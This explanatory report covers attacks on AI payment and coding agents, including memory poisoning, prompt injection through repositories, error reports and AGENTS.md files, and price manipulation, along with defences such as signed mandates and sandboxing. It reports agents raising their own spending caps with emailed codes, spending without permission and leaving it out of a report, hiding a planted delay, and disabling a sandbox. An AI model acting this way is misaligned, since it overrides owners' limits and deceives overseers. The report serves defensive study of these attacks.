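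The transfer request was legitimate and contained no injection, and a filter that checked every incoming message on X would have found nothing. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the memory database of another ElizaOS agent and caused the same kind of redirection. Database access is harder to get, although many bots keep their memory on outside hosting services.

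Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attack cases. They compared instructions planted in a tool's output with false entries placed in memory, under three sets of standing instructions. The default set had no special warnings about attacks, the "secure" set warned the agent about suspicious content, and the "confirmation" set told it to get the user's agreement before any transaction. The table gives the results on trading tasks for two of the four models they tested, both since superseded.

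| Model and instructions | Success of planted text | Success of false memory | Tasks completed with no attack (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 75% | 96% | 68 |
| GPT-4o, secure | 22% | 74% | 71 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 4% | 44% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | under 1% | 74% | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, secure | under 1% | 57% | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | under 1% | 36% | 61 |

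Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed planted text on these tasks, but it followed false memories in more than a third of cases, even when instructed to ask for confirmation first. The confirmation rule also made GPT-4o nearly useless, probably in part because the test had no user to confirm anything.

The gap between the two attacks may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. CrAIBench puts the false entry straight into the prompt, so its figures measure what an agent does once its memory is poisoned and don't account for how hard the poisoning is. In a transcript in the paper, the memory also appears under the user's role, which a model trained to rank its sources would give more weight than tool output. Some real agents may load memory in a similar way, but a developer could choose a less trusted role.

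Training helped more than warnings did. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary ones. The success rate of memory attacks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent, and the model completed slightly more legitimate tasks than before. But the test used only single-step tasks and attacks of the same general kind as those in the training data, whereas an attacker who knew about the training would look for a different approach.

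The more dependable fix is to control what enters memory. Mao and colleagues recommend that each entry include its source and the time it was written, and that the system reject entries from untrusted sources. They also suggest expiry dates, because even a genuine entry can do harm once it is out of date, for instance if it gives a limit that the company has since lowered. These measures would help little if the agent still shared one memory among strangers. Keeping each user's history separate would have prevented a Discord user's false record from affecting someone else's payment.

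### False prices and signals

An attacker can also change the data an agent reasons from without touching its instructions. If a compromised tool reports that a token costs half its true price, even a trading agent that works perfectly will buy or sell at the wrong moment. A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not catch the false price, because it contains none. Stricter filtering might also remove information the agent urgently needs. Mao and colleagues give the example of a headline about a market crash.

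Social media sentiment is easier to fake than a price. Patlan and colleagues describe an attacker who uses many accounts on X or Discord to praise a token. An agent that trades on sentiment buys the token, the price rises, and the attacker sells. People have long fallen for this scheme, but an agent may act within seconds and at any hour.

A slower attack works through an oracle, a service that supplies outside information such as prices to programs on a blockchain. The attacker distorts prices only slightly each time, so every trade looks reasonable on its own and passes a check on single trades, but the loss builds up over weeks. To find the loss, someone has to compare the agent's overall position with an independent source of prices.

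The *sandwich attack* exploits the delay before a transaction becomes final. On many blockchains, anyone can see pending orders. Say an agent is about to spend 10,000 dollars on a token that costs 1 dollar. The attacker sees the order, buys first and pushes the price up to 1.03. The agent gets about 9,700 tokens instead of 10,000, and the attacker immediately sells at a profit. The agent can defend itself by setting a maximum price, so that the order fails if the price has moved too far, but a tight limit will also cancel legitimate orders on a volatile day. It can also send its order through a private channel, which Mao and colleagues say adds a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds.

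Agents that run on the same few models may also make the same mistake at once. One fake news story could lead them all to sell, causing a crash. Each sale would fall within its agent's spending cap, so no control on a single agent would prevent this. Mao and colleagues instead suggest relying on exchanges, which can halt trading, and on rules that require large fleets of agents to use different models.

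There is less evidence for these attacks on AI agents than for attacks that use injected text. Patlan and colleagues did not test the fake-sentiment attack, and Mao and colleagues describe price manipulation without measuring how often it deceives agents. Sandwich attacks are an established problem in cryptocurrency trading, but it is still unclear whether agents are more vulnerable to them than other traders are.

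### Twelve routes from one layer to another

Mao and colleagues organise all these threats along five dimensions. *Agent integrity* concerns whether something has corrupted the agent's decisions. *Transaction authorisation* concerns whether the agent's payments stay within what its owner allowed. *Inter-agent trust* covers threats in dealings between agents, such as false identities and rigged negotiations. *Market manipulation* covers false signals and coordinated trades. *Regulatory compliance* covers problems such as money laundering through a chain of agents, where it may be unclear who counts as the customer.

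They then looked for attacks that begin in one part of a system and cause harm in another. They listed the main layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, key custody, price feeds and compliance. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a failure in the first could bypass the second's defences and cause harm there, which produced twelve attack vectors. The last column counts the works they cite as direct evidence, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment.

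| Vector | What happens | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Transaction | Planted text triggers a signed payment | 3 works |
| Tool-to-Reasoning | A tool returns false data and the agent decides wrongly | 3 works |
| Tool-to-Transaction | A tool alters the payment after the agent has decided correctly | 3 works |
| Supply-to-Integrity | A plugin with a hidden function changes transactions | 2 works |
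| Agent-to-Market | Another agent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation | 2 works |
| Oracle-to-Position | Small errors in a price feed add up to a large loss | 2 works |
| Collusion-to-Escrow | Agents that judge whether a job is finished conspire to release the payment | 2 works; called speculative in one passage |
| Prompt-to-Key | Planted text gets past the barrier around the signing key | 1 work |
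| Identity-to-Market | Fake identities earn trust, then manipulate a market together | 1 work |
| Negotiation-to-Compliance | Agents split payments to stay under reporting thresholds | 1 work |
| Model-to-Authorization | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | 1 work; called speculative |
| Regulation-to-Integrity | A gap in the rules allows money laundering | 1 work; called speculative |

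Mao and colleagues consider Prompt-to-Transaction, Tool-to-Reasoning, Tool-to-Transaction and Supply-to-Integrity the most immediate risks, because each turns something public or externally supplied into an authorised payment. The two tool vectors need different defences. Comparing a price with a second source catches false data, but it doesn't stop a tool from swapping the recipient's address after the agent has made a sound decision. To catch the swap, the system has to compare the final payment with the one the agent intended.

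The evidence column warrants some caution. Three vectors rest on a single work but are not labelled "speculative". The two works cited for Collusion-to-Escrow, a protocol's documentation and a proposed technical standard, describe how agents should hold and release payments, but neither records agents conspiring. One of the three works cited for Prompt-to-Transaction, the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, showed that indirect injection works but did not study financial agents. The Bankr theft considerably strengthens the case for that vector because it involved real money and a live service.

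The list also fits some cases badly. As worded, it would class the AIXBT theft as Prompt-to-Transaction alongside Bankr, although better login security might have prevented the AIXBT theft and would have made no difference to Bankr. Memory poisoning has no vector of its own. Mao and colleagues discuss it under agent integrity, so a team working only from the twelve vectors would have to add it.

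## Payment and trading agents: what authorises a transaction

Bankr's bot paid a thief because the order came from the account that owned the wallet, even though a stranger had composed it. Any bank or wallet provider faces the same problem when an agent requests a payment, because it must determine whether the account holder authorised it or only the agent did. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, breaks the question into what the user authorised, what the agent had permission to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. The credential the agent uses determines how much of this a bank can establish.

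### Four ways to give an agent spending power

The simplest arrangement is a *shared login*, in which the customer gives the agent her password. The bank sees an ordinary login, so it cannot set a lower transaction limit for the agent than for her.

With a *delegated token*, the bank issues the agent its own credential, which might allow it to read balances and pay up to $200 a day. The bank then knows that an agent is acting, and the customer can cancel the token without changing her password. But the token only shows that a request is within its scope, so a hijacked agent can still pay the wrong person $150.

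Some cryptocurrency agents hold the wallet's private key, which gives them unlimited control over the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls such control a poor fit for autonomous agents. It recommends spending caps, approved recipients, time limits and emergency revocation, with the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. A cap in the wallet's software applies regardless of the model's input, unlike a cap written into the agent's prompt.

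The fourth arrangement is a *signed mandate*, a statement of what the agent may buy. The user approves it, and the companies handling the purchase check it with ordinary code outside the model.

| Arrangement | What the bank or wallet can verify | What limits a hijacked agent | How the owner ends access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | Someone has the password | Only the limits on the customer's own account | Change the password |
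| Delegated token | This agent has permission for this type of action | The token's scope | Cancel the token |
| Key held by the agent | Someone has the key | Nothing, unless the wallet adds limits | Move the money to a new wallet |
| Signed mandate | The user approved purchases of this kind | The mandate's conditions | Mainly let the mandate expire |

### One purchase under AP2

The best-documented mandate system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*), where a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing payment specifications from it.

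The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. The documentation of UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the Checkout Mandate as protection for the business and the Payment Mandate as protection for the funds. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

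AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition sneakers costing $199. If the user is away when the agent buys them, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate naming the shoe and one approved shop, and an open Payment Mandate allowing up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
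2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows her the conditions. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. They name the agent's public key, which others use to recognise its signature, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the shop's record, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the record.
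5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that stores her card. The provider checks the amount and the payee, then issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks that the cart matches the record it signed and meets her conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

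If the user is present, she approves the final cart on the trusted surface, and the agent does not need to sign for her. A shop that is unsure whether an order meets her conditions can also ask her to return and confirm it.

AP2 assumes that prompt injection cannot be prevented, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It requires all checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to customers. A planted instruction can therefore influence what the agent proposes, but the credential provider's code will still reject a $900 payment if the limit is $200.

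| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's, on the checkout record | The shop offered these items at this price | Whether the goods are genuine |
| The user's, on the open mandates | She approved these conditions on a trusted surface | Whether she understood them, and what led the agent to propose them |
| The agent's, on the closed mandates | The holder of the agent's key chose this purchase | Whether planted text influenced the choice |
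| The shop's and the processor's, on the receipts | They accepted or rejected the purchase | Whether the goods arrived |

The user's signature can be weaker than the table suggests, because AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after asking for the user's consent. That signature proves only that the provider vouches for the consent, so everyone else has to trust the provider to keep the key away from the agent.

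### A valid signature on a bad purchase

Suppose fake reviews lead the agent to recommend a shop that sells counterfeits. The agent drafts a mandate naming that shop, and the user approves it because the name looks plausible and the price reasonable. All the signatures are valid and all the checks succeed. AP2 relies on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage from this kind of manipulation, here to $200. The records would show what the user approved, but not that someone had deceived her, and the shop could use them as evidence against her. AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

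A hijacked agent might get around the $200 limit by signing two purchases against one open mandate, for a total of $398. AP2 requires the ordinary code around the shopping agent to prevent this. It allows the payment companies to reject the duplicate but doesn't require them to. If the attacker has also taken over that code, the limit holds only if one of those companies tracks purchases against the mandate and rejects the second one.

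Developers can also set the limits badly. An amount limit applies to each payment, so a mandate that allows $200 a day for 30 days permits $6,000 unless it also sets a total budget. The documentation defines amount limits in whole cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who confuses dollars with cents will get the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

### One purchase under x402

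The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, suits small purchases between machines. Mao and colleagues outline how it works. Suppose a trading agent wants one reading from a paid price feed:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the price.
2. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions.
3. The agent makes the payment without asking anyone.
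4. The agent repeats the request and receives the price.

The server doesn't need an existing billing relationship with the buyer, which makes x402 convenient for an agent that uses dozens of services a day. A successful payment shows that someone able to spend from the wallet has paid, but not that the wallet's owner wanted the data, and the exchange includes no step for her to approve the purchase. If a planted link sends the agent to a worthless feed at an inflated price, any protection has to come from limits on the wallet.

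AP2 and x402 can work together. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays while the user is away, with AP2 supplying the evidence of permission and x402 moving the money. Mao and colleagues found that, at the start of 2026, x402 had some early use but no formal standard, and AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation.

### How much can a spending cap save?

For an agent with a daily cap, the owner can work out the most that a thief could take:

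maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone stops the agent

Suppose a wallet holds $10,000 and has a cap of $200 a day. If the owner checks the account once a week, she can lose at most $1,400. If an alert lets her stop the agent on the day of the first theft, she can lose at most $200. A day here runs from one reset of the cap to the next, so if the cap resets at midnight, a thief can take $400 within a few minutes by paying himself just before and just after midnight.

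The formula holds only if the cap stays where the owner set it. If the agent can raise the cap to $10,000, it can empty the wallet in one payment, and even a daily check comes too late. The maximum loss is then the wallet's whole balance, plus anything the owner adds before she notices.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, tested whether agents would raise their own spending caps. It used a wallet service from Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. Changing a cap from the wallet's command-line program requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave an agent the wallet, a web browser and access to the owner's email, a common combination in personal assistants. Its standing instructions were to act only on the user's instructions and to treat emails as data. The wallet held 10 USDC of real money,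 with a cap of 0.01 USDC a day. No task mentioned the cap or how to change it.

They ran three experiments on ten models, with 20 runs per model in each.

| Task | What the attacker did | Models that raised the cap in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | No attacker | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the same invoices | Sent an email encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
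| Summarise the inbox | Posed as the user by email and asked for 0.02 USDC | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

PYMNTS covered the study in November under the headline *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), but the nine-in-ten figure comes from the experiment in which nobody tricked the agent. The cap prevented the agent from completing the task, so the agent read the code in the inbox and approved its own request. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did this. It paid what the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices.

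The attacker's email in the second experiment did not clearly help the attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when the email was present, because they recognised it as a likely attack and deferred to the user. In the third experiment, Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid the impostor and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once, while the newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. Falling for an attacker and overriding the owner's limit to finish a task are separate failures, and a model that is good at spotting hostile emails can still override the limit.

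"Nine of ten" counts models, so a model that raised the cap once in 20 runs counts the same as one that did it every time. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the rates varied widely and did not follow the models' general ability. With only 20 runs, a model that raises the cap one time in ten also has about a 12 percent chance of never doing so in the test. The experiments covered a single wallet service, and the agent could read the inbox that received the codes. The sums were tiny, and models might be less likely to raise a $200 cap than a one-cent cap that looks like a leftover test setting. On the other hand, the researchers used the same attack emails for all the models, so an attacker who knew which model a victim used might do better.

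### Approval that the agent cannot give itself

After the researchers reported their results, Circle added a warning against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes. This advice is sensible but may be hard to follow, because a user who blocks the email tool may forget that the agent's browser is still logged in to the same inbox.

Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that the weakness goes beyond email. No protocol can accept the owner's genuine approvals and also reject every forgery if all her communication with the wallet service passes through a computer the agent controls, and she and the service share no secret beforehand. The agent sees everything she sees, so it can work out what she would send to approve a payment and send that itself.

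A separate device can solve the problem, but only if it meets two conditions. First, it must either show the owner something the agent cannot read or receive something from her that the agent cannot fake, such as a button press. Likewise, the service must be able either to send the device secrets that the agent cannot read or to recognise messages that only the device could have sent. In practice, the device has to prove to the service that it generated its own key. According to the research behind the Countersign prototype, common authenticator apps and hardware wallets do not meet these conditions. Countersign is a phone app that asks for a button press or a fingerprint and signs with a key held in the phone's secure hardware.

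AP2 lets the trusted surface be part of the shopping agent's own application, provided that ordinary code rather than the model runs it. This protects the user if the model has read a planted instruction, but not if the agent has taken over the machine, because it could then show her one purchase and submit another. A wallet app on a separate phone is safer, although no device can verify that she read the screen before pressing the button.

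The agent may also affect the other factor in the loss formula, the number of days until someone stops it. Ofonagoro (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that an OpenAI research agent had used test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. An owner who learns about payments only from her agent's summaries could miss a theft for months. She needs a record that comes directly from the bank or wallet and that the agent cannot edit.

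### Who pays when a customer's agent goes wrong

In late October 2026, Axios reported that US banks had found signs of AI agents acting inside customers' accounts. According to The Blaze (2026), many of the agents appeared to be using valid logins, while others seemed to have got in without permission.

Several banks have since stated in their terms of service that if a customer gives an outside agent access to her account, they treat its actions as her own. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citibank, Citizens and PNC, and The Blaze adds Wells Fargo. TechRadar reports that this applies even when the agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. A Citibank spokesperson said that customers who grant such access "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents". Under that wording, a customer would not be responsible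 for an agent that broke in without permission, but a customer who had once shared her password might find it hard to prove what had happened. Consumer-protection law may also limit which terms a bank can impose on its customers.

The banks have a reasonable case for not covering these losses. A bank did not choose the customer's agent, cannot see what the agent has read and cannot fix it. When the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank has little evidence that anyone else is acting. Many banks already required customers to log in themselves. A bank that covered these losses would in effect be insuring every agent on the market, including carelessly built ones.

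But the customer can't easily prevent the loss either. She usually can't judge how well an agent resists attacks, and if she shares her password, she can't limit what the agent does with it. Only the bank can offer her a narrower credential. David Sacks, a technology investor, argues in remarks quoted by The Blaze that banks should support agents that act at a customer's direction. He points to American Express, which lets users of Meta's Muse assistant grant, limit and revoke access to their accounts. He considers read-only access a sensible interim step and says banks should be careful about full access with the customer's own credentials. Google and Anthropic have both released read-only tools for analysing spending, according to TechRadar.

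The banks already apply similar limits to their own agents. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, describes banks restricting those agents' credentials, limiting how long they can work and blocking their access to passwords and records. One source said banks also need to record what each agent did and whether a person approved it. A bank could apply much of this to a customer's agent if it issued the agent its own token. Citibank's terms put no extra liability on customers who use the bank's own AI tools. That is fair, because the bank controls those tools, but it gives customers a reason to avoid competing ones.

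A delegated token would not settle every dispute. If a customer limits her agent to $200 a day and a fraudster gets $150 out of it, the payment is within her limit, and someone still has to bear the loss. But the bank would know which agent had acted and under what limit. It could then hold the customer responsible for losses within that limit and accept responsibility for any payment it allowed beyond it. With a shared password, the bank cannot divide responsibility this way, and the customer risks everything in the account.

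## Coding agents: hostile instructions in repositories, issues and logs

A hijacked coding agent can expose almost everything that the developer using it can access, whereas a hijacked payment agent can lose the money it controls. Coding agents also routinely run programs that strangers wrote.

### What a coding agent holds, reads and does

An attacker is most likely to want credentials, such as keys to a company's cloud servers, a GitHub access token or passwords saved in project files. Build secrets, the credentials that an automated system uses to test and publish software, can be even more valuable, because a thief could use them to send customers a doctored version of the product. Source code is also an asset, since a competitor may want to copy it and an attacker may want to change it unnoticed.

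Most entry points are in or around the *repository*, the folder that holds a project's files and their history.

| Text the agent reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| README (the project's introductory file), code comments and test files | The project's owners, and anyone whose changes they accept |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and the comments on them | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |
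| Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |
| Error reports from a live website | Often anyone who visits the site |
| Output of programs and tests | The author of any program the agent runs |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | The project's owners, and any program that can write to the folder |

Hostile instructions can work even in a short text field. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, cites earlier demonstrations in which researchers used pull request titles and issue comments to steal credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents.

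A coding agent's consequential actions are running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), editing files, committing changes to the project's history and making network requests. A shell command can do all the others, so removing an agent's email tool achieves little if it can still run commands with an open network connection. File edits matter because some files determine which programs run later, and a commit can carry a bad edit to every colleague's computer.

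### Why reading leads so quickly to running

READMEs normally contain instructions, so an instruction in one isn't suspicious in the way it would be in a hotel receipt. A developer who asks an agent to get a project running is asking it to follow the README author's instructions, and a filter that rejected every command in a README would make the agent useless for the job. The filter would have to recognise which commands are harmful, and that often depends on what they trigger.

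Coding agents also run code to check their own work. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, notes that these agents therefore execute arbitrary code by design. The program's author can then try again to influence the agent through an error message in the output. The agent's harness can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA warns that the harness cannot see or control what happens once that command launches another program.

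In some attacks, the code runs before the model reads anything. Many editors and agents ask the developer whether she trusts a newly opened folder. If she says yes, they may run tasks that the folder's author defined. Datadog Security Labs describes a real campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and the developers' editor then ran such a task. Google Cloud reports a similar file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. One of its analysts confirmed that the file was malicious, and its threat researchers linked it to a known group. These attacks deceive the developer, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not stop them.

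### A repository with no malicious code

In June 2026 Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which collects and publishes research on weaknesses in AI systems, showed how ordinary setup work can give an attacker control of a developer's computer. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, set out the path:

1. A developer gives Claude Code a link to a repository and asks it to get the project running.
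2. The agent reads the setup notes and installs the software they list.
3. It tries to use the project, which stops with an error. The error message says that the project needs initialising and names the command for doing so.
4. The agent runs that command. It starts a script that looks up a setting in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and runs the result as a command.
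5. The attacker controls that directory entry. His command connects the computer to his server and gives him an interactive session under the developer's account.

From there the attacker can read any credentials the developer has loaded and install a way to return later. The developer sees only two lines of output suggesting that setup went normally. The harmful command is stored outside the repository, so the attacker can replace it at any time without changing a file that someone might be monitoring.

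Hall and Engelbrecht write that every file in the repository passes review, but that depends on the reviewer. A script that runs whatever an outside server returns is a well-known warning sign, and a careful person who opened it would probably stop there. The agent didn't need to open the script, because the error message already contained the command to clear the error. And unlike an invoice with a planted line, the files contained no instruction that was out of place given the developer's request.

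A person who followed the same setup notes without reading the script would also have lost control of her computer. The agent makes this more likely because it removes the moments when she might have become suspicious, such as when a newly installed project failed and required another command. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but Hall and Engelbrecht tested only one agent and give no success rate.

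### Agentjacking: a fake error report

The 0DIN attacker has to get a developer to open his repository. Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found a way into projects that developers already have open. It targeted Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When a page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page sends Sentry a report using a key visible in the page's code. The key has to be public for this to work, and it only allows sending reports, not reading them.

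Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes how an attacker can use such a key to submit a false error report to Sentry. The report contains a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer later asks her agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server, treats the attacker's text as guidance and runs the command with her permissions. The attacker never contacts the developer or breaks into Sentry.

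Tenet reported an attack success rate of 85 percent in tests of coding agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

The last of these figures is the most informative because it involves agents in real companies. The 2,388 organisations are potentially exposed, but the attack works only if someone there connects an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. The 85 percent figure combines results for several products, so it would hide any large differences between them. All three numbers come from Tenet, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

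Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg, one of its researchers, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the false fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it does not apply the warning about outside data. His explanation is a guess about what happens inside the model, but it is consistent with Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models judge a passage's source by how it sounds.

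Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of text but declined to make a deeper change, calling the problem "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry is right that it cannot authenticate reports that any visitor's browser must be able to send. It could still distinguish the sender's words more clearly from its own advice when it passes a report to an agent, although a model may ignore the distinction. A more dependable safeguard is for the company that connects the agent to let the agent that reads error reports propose fixes but not run anything.

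### How often planted instructions succeed

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on repositories with planted instructions. In one task, the agent had to set up a project's working environment, and the planted instructions were in a configuration file.

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 31% | 33% |
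| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 25% | 33% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 39% |

These rates are well below Tenet's 85 percent, but they vary widely by task. In another task, with the instructions in a test file, the attack on Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 51 percent of the time, and the agent raised an alert in 10 percent of runs. In a third task, the attack succeeded 10 percent of the time and the agent never raised an alert. A company that tested only the third task would badly underestimate its risk.

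The harness matters as well as the model. On the task where Codex with GPT-5.4 failed half the time, the same model running in OpenCode failed 12 percent of the time. The percentages are consistent with roughly 40 runs each, so that gap is too large to be chance, but the gap between the two Codex models in the table could easily be chance. When the developer's request was vague and full of typing errors, the success rate in the table's first row rose from 31 to 38 percent, a difference of only two or three runs.

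None of these rates measures how often developers encounter attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions, or one for every 78,000 addresses. The motives included causing disruption, boosting reputations, protecting content from copying and identifying bots. An attacker who wants credentials would have more reason to plant text where coding agents work, so the open-web rate is a poor estimate of the rate in repositories.

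### Instruction files and lasting influence

A hostile comment on an issue affects an agent only when it reads that issue, but a hostile instruction file can influence it for longer. AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers record a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md. In *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, Vaughan (2026) explains that Codex loads AGENTS.md before it starts work, keeps it for the whole session and treats it as trusted. If someone commits a malicious version to the repository, it reaches everyone who downloads the project.

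NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports a test of this kind of attack on Codex. The team built a small program that depended on a malicious library, turned off the agent's internet access and asked Codex to change the program's greeting. The library ran during the build, detected that it was running under Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it.

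Codex inserted the delay. In a code comment, it also asked any AI summarising the change not to mention the delay, and the summary on the resulting pull request omitted it. The injection thus passed from the library to the agent and then to the summariser. The deception was incomplete, because the altered program that NVIDIA published still contains the old greeting. Anyone who ran it would have waited five minutes and then seen that the requested change was missing.

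NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what a compromised library already creates, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", since the attacker must already be able to run code in the project.

For the case NVIDIA tested, OpenAI is largely right. The library is part of the finished program, so its author could have put the delay in the library or had it edit the project's files during the build. The agent did add a misleading summary, and it can tailor a change to code the library's author has never seen. The change would also remain in the company's code after someone found and removed the library. These advantages help an attacker who has already compromised the library, but they don't give an attacker a new way to break in.

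The reply is much weaker when applied to instruction files in general, because an attacker can often plant one without running any code first. The simplest way is to include it in a public repository. Another is through a website, which can save a text file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security, a firm that monitors coding agents, found a hostile AGENTS.md aimed at Codex on a customer's computer, though nobody knows how the file got there.

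In Forever's tests, Codex installed the malicious software named in the file in more than 90 percent of attempts when a user opened Codex in that folder. The attack relied on Codex already trusting the folder because the user had worked there before. Codex first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project was open. Claude Code was harder to deceive and needed a different attack. About half the time, it followed a file that redirected its traffic, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server.

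Both attacks depended on the agent changing its own settings. An agent's developer could prevent that, or could refuse to treat the Downloads folder as a trusted project. Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed, but they excuse the design too easily.

### Which link each control breaks

A *disposable workspace* is a separate environment that the company creates for one task and then deletes. If the developer in the 0DIN demonstration had used one, the attacker would have gained control of a nearly empty machine and lost it when the task ended. NVIDIA prefers full virtual machines to lighter containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let hostile code escape. It also warns against reusing a workspace for long, because old credentials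 and code build up there.

*Restricted network access* means blocking connections except to approved addresses. In the 0DIN path, this breaks step 5, the connection to the attacker's server. It may also break step 4, depending on how the company handles DNS lookups, since a filter that checks only web traffic would let the lookup through. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs with network access off by default, which would break both steps. But step 2 would also fail, because installing software usually requires a download. The developer would then have to open the network, and the remaining protection would depend on whether she opened it to one package library or to everything.

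To keep *credentials out of reach*, NVIDIA recommends starting the workspace with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens from a separate program. The attacker in step 5 would then find little to steal, and a fake error report would do less damage. This control is weakest when the task itself needs a powerful credential, such as one for publishing a new release.

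*Protected configuration files* are files that the agent can read but not change. NVIDIA wants no exceptions, even with the user's approval. This protection would have stopped the settings changes in Forever's tests. In NVIDIA's own test, the library wrote the AGENTS.md file, so restricting the agent's editing tool would have had no effect. The operating system has to enforce the restriction on every program in the workspace. Write protection doesn't help if the hostile file arrived with the repository, so Backslash Security advises companies to audit instruction files as they would a build script.

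| Control | 0DIN's repository | Fake error report | NVIDIA's planted AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable workspace | Confines the attacker and ends his access | Same | Deletes the file, but not a change already committed |
| Restricted network | Breaks the connection to the attacker, and the lookup if the rules cover DNS | Keeps stolen credentials from leaving for unapproved addresses | None: the test ran with internet access off |
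| Credentials out of reach | Leaves little to steal | Same | None: the attack stole nothing |
| Protected configuration files | Blocks some ways of keeping access | Same | Stops the library from writing the file |

These controls work only if the agent cannot switch them off. Forever also tested the browsers built into coding tools, and Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that when Cursor's sandbox blocked a planted command, the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the hostile page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor has since fixed the flaw. Willison has been exploring a design in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and sends code into it to run, which should at least keep that code away from the agent's own settings.

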